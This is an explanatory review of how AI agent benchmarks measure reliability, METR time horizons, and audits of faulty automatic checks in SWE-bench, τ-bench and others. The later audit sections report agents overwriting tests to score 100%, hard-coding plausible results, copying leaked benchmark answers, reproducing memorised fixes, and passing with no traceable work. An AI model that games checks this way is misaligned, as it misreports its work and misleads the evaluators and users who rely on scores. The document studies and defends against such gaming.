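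To compare progress over time, the researchers averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They excluded safety so that a good average could not hide rare but serious harm. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Some of that difference comes from how the score works. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so those metrics had little room to rise. Outcome consistency can fall as an agent improves, since an old model that fails nearly every GAIA task is very consistent, while a successor that solves half of them may not be. The slow rise of the combined score is therefore weaker evidence than the low outcome consistency of the newest models, which means their users do get different results from the same request.

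Rabanser and colleagues also argue for measuring reliability separately, rather than assuming that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would always give the same result and could always be fully confident. But current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve. As long as agents make mistakes, an operator can't tell from accuracy alone whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or on different ones each time.

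This is a good answer for the agents people can use today, but the objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.64, and at 99% the minimum is 0.96. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness, because an agent that always succeeds on one wording of a task may still fail on another.

### Measured intraclass correlations

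Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC, the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks, by running agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. These are their results for GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search:

| | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
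|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 77.3% | 0.50 |

In the coding experiment, the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured imply similar ICC values, roughly 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.7 for Devstral 2 in the configurations tabulated above. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten passes.

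Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. Their figures for FRAMES count against this rule. GPT-5 has a lower ICC than GPT-4o there, but its higher accuracy outweighs this. By the formula for pass^2, GPT-5 has a 68% chance of answering the same question correctly twice in a row, compared with 57% for GPT-4o.

The ICC and the Princeton measure can also rank agents' consistency differently. On GAIA level 3, the ICC is twice as high for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o, but outcome consistency, the Princeton measure, is about 0.62 for GPT-5 and 0.83 for GPT-4o when calculated from the same variances. GPT-4o scores higher on outcome consistency because it nearly always fails, which counts as consistent. Both measures are hard to interpret without the agents' accuracy.

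Estimates of the ICC from few runs were too high. GPT-4o's ICC on level 3 fell steadily from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues did not subtract the variation between questions that comes from chance, and this omission alone would produce a fall of about that size. They recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for easier tasks and at least 32 for hard ones, but a corrected estimate should need fewer.

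### Why an agent fails a task it has already solved

These measures don't explain why results change from run to run. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested three possible causes on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. With GPT-5 as its model, their agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

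The first experiment aimed to remove randomness from three smaller open models by setting the temperature to 0 and using a method of computation that prevents other requests on the server from affecting the rounding. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. With these settings, Qwen3-VL-8B still solved an average of 29.3% of tasks in a single run, far more than it solved in all three, so some of the variation must have come from outside the model, presumably from the desktop and the websites it visited. Making the agent write a plan once and follow it on every run brought no consistent improvement over the original random setting.

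Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then tried several changes with three stronger models. The table gives the share of tasks that each solved in all three runs.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
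| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with a revised plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

The cosmetic changes, such as a different wallpaper, cursor size or dock position, lowered Claude's score by 5.5 points, although none of them should matter to the task. The smaller drop for GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

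Clearer instructions helped all three models. One task, for example, is to make Times New Roman the default font, which could mean the default for the open document or for all future documents. Only the second passes the check. An agent that switches between the two readings across runs will pass some and fail others, even if it carries out both perfectly. Explaining the mistake after a failure helped more than only asking the agent to try again, so the benefit did not come only from the extra attempts.

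The evidence that changing plans between runs causes failures is weaker. For the last two rows of the table, a language model compared earlier runs of the same task, knowing which had passed, and wrote a plan for the next round. GPT-5 and Kimi improved, but Claude did not. The plan also contained information about what works, so the improvement may have come from that information rather than from following the same plan every time. The earlier test, in which the agent repeated a plan written without that information, suggests that the quality of the plan matters more than using the same one each time.

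The gain from clarified instructions also needs qualifying, because the new wording could repeat mistakes in the automatic checks. GPT-5 wrote the instructions by reading each check's code and adding whatever the check required that the original instruction left out. The researchers corrected 25 of the results by hand because the new wording had made the task impossible or given away the answer. One original task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but its check only accepts a document with exactly three entries. Agents that listed five, as the user had asked, failed all three runs. After GPT-5 changed the instruction to ask for three addresses, the agents passed all three.

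Before the rewrite, outcome consistency on that task would have been a perfect 1. Repeating a task measures whether its result stays the same, not whether the check is correct, so no number of runs would have exposed the fault. Such tasks can be common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken.

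## Success measured against the length of the task

A success rate depends on which tasks are in the benchmark, so two agents that each score 60% on different benchmarks may differ greatly in ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts results on a common scale, the time each task takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, on this scale, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025.

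### From human times to a horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR relies mainly on expert estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

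The agent then attempts each task several times. The original study used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR now uses six. Each run passes or fails an automatic check, and reviewers look at runs in which the agent may have cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The fit chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

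80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an imaginary agent attempts five unrelated tasks eight times each:

| Human time | Passes out of 8 | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 7 | 88% |
| 16 minutes | 6 | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 4 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 2 | 27% |
| 1,024 minutes | 1 | 12% |

The best fit has h = 64 minutes and β = 0.73. The 50% horizon is therefore 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 64 × (1/4)^(1/0.73), or just under 10 minutes.

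An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks the length of its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, six runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of the tasks.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.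 Fithian's version also predicted held-out results better.

### Why the newest estimates are so uncertain

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By early 2026 it was several times longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours.

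METR calculates these intervals by resampling. It draws groups of related tasks at random from its collection, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each group and runs within each task. It fits the curve to the new sample and repeats this many times. If the collection has few long tasks, the result depends heavily on which of them are drawn.

A second imaginary agent shows how large the effect can be. On the five tasks above, it passes 8, 8, 7, 6 and 5 runs out of 8. It passes more than half its runs on the longest task, which takes a person 17 hours, so its estimated 50% horizon is about 26 hours, longer than any of the tasks. With one more pass on the longest task, the estimate would be 56 hours, and with one fewer it would be 15. The same changes would move the 80% horizon only between 3.3 and 5.9 hours, because some of the tasks are shorter than that and some are longer.

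METR has tried to keep up by adding longer tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That was soon too few, and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

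The choice of curve also matters near the end of the range. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and those failures make the fitted logistic curve flatter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a test in which every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this could only improve the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Most of these changes are within the confidence intervals, which are wide.

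### Does success decay at a constant rate?

The logistic curve is a convenient shape with no theory of failure behind it. Ord's constant-risk proposal supplies one. If every additional minute of human time carries the same risk λ, success decays in the way a radioactive substance does:

P(success) = e^(−λt)

The 50% horizon is the t at which this equals 0.5, which is ln(2)/λ, or 0.693/λ. The 80% horizon is ln(1/0.8)/λ, or 0.223/λ. Dividing one by the other removes λ:

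50% horizon / 80% horizon = 0.693/0.223 ≈ 3.1

The ratio of an agent's 50% time horizon to its 80% time horizon should therefore be the same however capable the agent is. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should have an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours.

METR's estimates for later models have larger ratios. GPT-5's ratio is 5.5, based on the 80% horizon of 25 minutes given in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025). Opus 4.6's is roughly 10. These agents therefore fail more on short tasks, relative to long ones, than constant decay allows. As before, this could reflect either a risk of failure that falls as a task goes on or a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

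But some of the discrepancy comes from the measurement. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting method made every curve slightly too flat, which increased the ratio for strong models. Errors in the human times probably increase the ratio too. In METR's test with no failures below 15 minutes, the ratio for Opus 4.6 was only a little over 4.

METR also compared how well different curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same β for every model did best. This supports Ord's idea that all agents have the same ratio, but not the value of 3.1. The Weibull curve, which lets the risk rise or fall during a task and includes constant decay as a special case, did about as well as METR's standard curve.

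The choice matters most to people who need high reliability. Constant decay puts the 99% horizon at 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or 2 minutes for GPT-5. The logistic curve through GPT-5's two published horizons puts the 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Human time and the number of steps

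A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for a person, not how long an agent can work. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR also doesn't count short tasks joined together as a long one, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Errors that compound from step to step would produce Ord's constant decay only if the number of steps grew in proportion to human time.

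The length of a run is also a poor guide to whether it succeeded. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 51 published research papers with their code. For each paper, the agent had to set up a blank computer so that one of the experiments would run. A hidden check then ran a small version of that experiment. The table shows how much text each model processed, in millions of tokens, as a rough measure of trajectory length.

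| | Success rate | Tokens per solved run | Tokens per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 1.63 | 2.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 1.84 | 2.36 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 1.49 | 2.94 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 0.45 | 0.66 |

Gemini used the most tokens overall but came third, while the weakest model used the fewest. Within each model, failed runs were longer on average. This does not show that length causes failure, because harder tasks take more work and the agent is more likely to fail them. Failed runs also contained more repeated attempts at the same thing.

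Many runs failed because the agent stopped too soon. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent decided it had finished, often after running a test that differed from the experiment or was easier. Most of GPT-5.4-Mini's failures were of this kind, and its failed runs averaged 5.8 minutes, compared with 10.2 for its successful ones. A limit on the number of steps would not have prevented those failures.

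### Which tasks, whose time and how clean

Critics object that the horizon is estimated from too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original collection had just 14 tasks. METR agrees that task selection is the largest source of uncertainty, but replies that the confidence intervals already include it.

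A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. The main cause was a handful of machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

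METR's reply answers only part of the objection. Resampling shows how the horizon would change with a different mixture of the existing tasks, but it can't account for kinds of work missing from the collection. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

The human times may also be inaccurate. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee, so someone who already knows the project would usually finish sooner. Leaving out failed attempts, on the other hand, makes the times too short, because the people who gave up might have needed much longer than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

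The growth rate is much less sensitive. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If all human times are too long by the same factor, so are all horizons, and the doubling time stays the same. It would change if the error depended on the length of the task, for example because stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

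The most important practical objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, since they are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR accepts this. In its own studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when the grading covered the overall quality of the work.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Extending the trend to September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

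This comparison exaggerates the gap. Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of AI capability, whereas the 80% horizon METR measured for Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour. The human times may not be comparable either, since a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes could take one of METR's professionals much longer. Even so, a newer model had a shorter horizon on work inside OpenAI than an older model had on METR's tasks, which fits METR's finding about messy work.

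METR's November update included some work of this kind, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They did see progress, rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish because people have to grade it.

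## Audits of automatic goal-completion checks

Pass rates and time horizons both depend on an automatic check of whether each run reached its goal. The check can accept a failed run (a false pass) or reject a successful one (a false fail). Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have rechecked the best-known agent benchmarks task by task and found many errors of both kinds.

### How the checks work

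Most coding benchmarks use hidden tests. Each problem in SWE-bench comes from a bug report that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved, and the tests come from their fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others already pass and are run again to check that the agent has broken nothing else. The agent sees the report and the code but none of the tests, and its solution has to pass them all.

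Another method is to run the agent's program and a correct one on the same random inputs and compare the results. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, used this method but varied only the values in the inputs, not their shape or memory layout. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this limited testing overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

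When the task is to change something, as in τ-bench, the check compares the final database with an expected one. The answer key has to allow every acceptable end state, and the comparison has to include the records the agent should have left alone. The check does not grade what the agent looked up. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared runs with a successful reference run of the same task. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. They concluded that agents fail mainly at the steps that change something. This is partly because the check grades only those changes and the text of the replies.

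A question with a known answer can be graded by comparing text. If the whole reply has to match, an agent that writes "1,200 dollars" instead of "$1,200" fails. If the right answer only has to appear somewhere in the reply, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent could pass by copying out the entire database. Some benchmarks have a language model compare the meanings instead, which adds that model's errors.

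For long tasks, a benchmark can give partial credit for milestones. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, gives incomplete work proportional credit, but its grading scripts also contain what Sediqin and colleagues call gates, checks that set the whole score to zero if they fail. Some gates check the substance of the work, such as whether a value is right. Others check only its format, so a correct analysis can score zero because a label is missing from a data file. Partial credit distinguishes agents that nearly succeed from those that make no progress. However, an average of 50% can mean that an agent finished half the tasks or that it half-finished all of them, and some half-finished tasks, such as changing a customer's flight, are of no use to the customer.

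### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Let T be the share of runs that really reach the goal, a the chance that the check passes a run that did not, and b the chance that it fails a run that did. A recorded pass is either a real success that the check accepted or a failure that it missed, so

observed pass rate = T × (1 − b) + (1 − T) × a

Solving for T gives

T = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

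If a check's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, the check shrinks the gaps between agents but doesn't change their ranking. With both rates at 10%, a real lead of 10 points is measured as 8 points.

An automatic check can reverse the ranking of two agents if its errors affect them differently. Suppose some hidden tests look for a function name that the bug report never mentions. Agent A writes good fixes but chooses its own names, so its fixes can fail these tests. Agent B saw many of the original fixes in training, so it uses the expected names, but it also more often writes code that passes the tests without fixing the bug.

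| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (T) | 70% | 60% |
| False passes among unsuccessful runs (a) | 5% | 20% |
| False fails among successful runs (b) | 20% | 5% |
| Observed pass rate | 57.5% | 65% |

Agent A's observed rate is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05, and agent B's is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20. The formula recovers the true rates if the evaluator knows each agent's own a and b. Using only the averages, 12.5% for both kinds of error, the evaluator would get 60% for A and 70% for B, when the true rates are 70% for A and 60% for B.

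Auditors cannot observe a and b directly, because they would need to know in advance which runs succeeded. They can read a sample of recorded passes and a sample of recorded failures. If a share u of the passes turn out to be wrong and a share v of the failures turn out to be right, then

T = observed pass rate × (1 − u) + (1 − observed pass rate) × v

An auditor who reads only failures can therefore only raise the estimate, and one who reads only passes can only lower it.

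### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping the 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 of those 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

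In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details of the developers' own solution. One task was to add variable types to the diagrams that a tool draws of Python programs. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name crashes before the tests can check it. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered work the agent had not been asked to do. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs in one function at once. The tests cover all three, but the problem description covers only one. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

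The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Serious false fails are unlikely among the other 362, since o3 solved those problems consistently and the tests must accept at least its solutions. Selecting problems by model failures, however, does not reveal false passes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's problems without a correct fix. They also say that insufficient tests put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order.

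If no agent could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the slowdown that prompted the audit may have come largely from the tests. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI wanted to know how.

### Memorised solutions

The tests for one of those problems, from Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The benchmark's problems come from public projects, whose code and release notes can end up in a model's training data.

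To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the official solution and had up to 15 turns to draw out whatever the other model had memorized. All three models reproduced details that were unlikely to be guesses. Given one line of a description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact code of the fix. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini reproduced parts of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

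GPT-5 could have given away part of an answer in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems, but they do not show how many points this added to any score, because a model that had seen a fix might have been able to write it anyway. Having seen a fix helps most where the tests are unfair, because the model has also seen the names the tests expect, as agent B has in the worked example. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but does not say how much more likely. It stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

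### The replacement

SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, and 731 of them are public. OpenAI also audited this benchmark, after the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and examining the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

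OpenAI again found strict tests and unstated requirements, the main faults in SWE-bench Verified. It also found tests that covered too little and prompts that misled the agent. In one task, the agent had to change a web forum so that people could register with an invitation and no email address, but every registration in the tests includes an email address, so the new feature goes untested. In another, an operator should return "true" when a value is absent from a list. The tests require "false" because they came from an early version of the project in which the developers had made a mistake, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

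The two reviews differed most on tests that cover too little, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI agents in 4.1%. These flaws produce false passes and are harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to recheck a task that an agent passed. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the 30% figure excludes any flaws the filter missed.

The best model, which scored 80.3%, must also have passed some of the broken tasks. The broken tasks it passed make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark if 27.4% of all tasks are broken, and at least 14.4% if 34.1% are. Some would have been easy to pass because their tests covered so little. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what an unfair test required. When OpenAI tested for contamination, it had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified,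 and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

Writing tasks from scratch does not prevent such errors. Yao and colleagues wrote τ-bench's tasks themselves and tested them repeatedly, but Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, a customer has a delayed flight that he does not want to change or cancel. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key includes a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists other kinds of error, including wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids, and requests that are impossible because the dates have passed.

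Cuadron and colleagues also found the simulated customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. In one task, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the check accepts only one of them.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys, filled in the missing details and tested three models on the original and corrected versions of the benchmark. Each score for the airline tasks is an average of three passes.

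| | Original tasks | Repaired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. With 50 tasks and three passes, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of up to about 4 points. The original order may therefore have meant little, but GPT-5's gain of almost 34 points is far too large to be chance. The repair both clarified the customers' requests and corrected the answer keys, and the scores do not show how much each change contributed. In retail, where Cuadron and colleagues estimated that errors had capped scores at about 92%, no model gained more than 9 points.

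Rabanser and colleagues dealt with the same errors by removing the 24 faulty tasks. Measured accuracy rose for all agents, though some of the rise could come from the changed mix of tasks if the faulty ones were also harder. Among the reliability measures, calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, improved most. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, since a wrong answer key can make an agent fail consistently. The top-ranked agent on Princeton's leaderboard succeeds in 83.1% of its runs on the remaining 26 tasks, so they are still hard enough to be useful.

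### A checklist for benchmark builders

Zhu and colleagues drew on problems like these to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first covers task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The second covers outcome validity, meaning that the check passes a run if and only if the run succeeded. The third covers reporting, such as whether the developers publish their data, admit known flaws and compare agents with suitable baselines. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven and reporting in all ten.

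The best-known example from these audits is an agent that does nothing. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something that the policy forbids, so the database should be unchanged at the end of the run. An agent that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by a GPT-4o agent that talked to customers. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, agents could score 100% without solving any tasks by overwriting the tests.

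The checklist also exposed false fails. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. This understated one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

Zhu and colleagues then used the checklist on CVE-Bench, a benchmark that some of them had helped build and that tests whether agents can attack websites. One of its checks looked for a particular command in the database log, but the command could appear there without having run. That fault alone inflated success rates by 32.5 points.

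Later benchmark developers have adopted the checklist and added to it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. The agent never sees the final test data, and a separate program computes the score, so the agent's code cannot affect it. An auditing agent then reads every trajectory for signs of gaming, and the developers compared its judgments with people's.

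### What the logs reveal

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, examined what agents had done to get their scores. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. In 21 of 36 comparisons, telling a model to reason for longer did not improve its accuracy. They also had a language model search 1,634 trajectories from three of the benchmarks for specific behaviours.

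In eight cases on AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web research, the agent used the benchmark's own answers, which it had found online in the published dataset or in a research paper. On two science benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The eight AssistantBench cases are few compared with 1,634 trajectories, but Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand only a sample of the runs that the model had flagged, which tests for false alarms but doesn't show how many cases the model missed.

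The logs also showed why some agents failed. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should leave the answer blank if they can't find it, but the scaffold's instructions were to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore wrote an explanation of why they had no answer, and the check graded the explanation as a wrong answer. In about 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway.

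The most serious discovery was that one agent in τ-bench's official software came with example conversations to imitate, some of which were actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the full set of runs. They dropped the agent from their analysis and, in December 2025, removed its results from the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

Auditors can do this work only if evaluators keep records. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues recommend saving the grader's input, instructions and decision along with the agent's trajectory. They consider the agent's written reasoning especially important because it often shows what the agent intends to do before the agent does it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) sets out a procedure for analyzing logs and uses it to check whether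 a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges worked as intended.

### Passes with no visible work behind them

Newer models still pass checks without doing the work. Sediqin and colleagues studied saved runs by five models from 2026 on Agents' Last Exam. They checked whether the values in each correct answer came from a program the agent had run, a file it had read or the prompt. If a task required a calculation and the right value appeared without any visible source, they counted the run as gamed. They counted 1 of 22 recorded passes as gamed for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

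"Gamed" may be too strong a word for some of these runs. It means that nobody could trace the calculation, and a model might have worked out a value in its reasoning. Sediqin and colleagues say the label does not imply an intention to cheat. The method also misses a lot. When they planted correct answers in runs that had looked clean, it caught 36 of 38 that had no visible source but only 2 of 45 that the agent's own code had written out, so an agent that hides a made-up value in a script would usually go undetected.

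They also reran the benchmark's own grading scripts on the saved work. For each model, between two and nine recorded passes became failures, and one or two recorded failures became passes.

Sediqin and colleagues combined these tests with two others: whether the agent had falsely claimed success, and whether five repeated runs gave similar results. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench met all four conditions. These figures understate how many passes were real, because an agent that honestly solves a task but fails it in one of the repeated runs does not meet the last condition. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 passes failed that condition, and some of those also failed others.

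### After the repair

An auditor can prove that a test is unfair by producing a correct solution that it rejects. Proving that a check has no faults left is much harder, because finding no false passes in a sample only puts an upper limit on how common they are. Some faults also become visible only when agents improve. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified but missed flaws that OpenAI found in 2026, after a stronger model had repeatedly failed the same problems.

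Correcting one kind of error can make another more common. In the task with the delayed flight, the original answer key wrongly required a certificate, so an agent that did nothing failed. The corrected key requires no change to the database, so the same agent now passes without answering the customer. A benchmark's users can allow for this if its developers publish the do-nothing score alongside the other scores.

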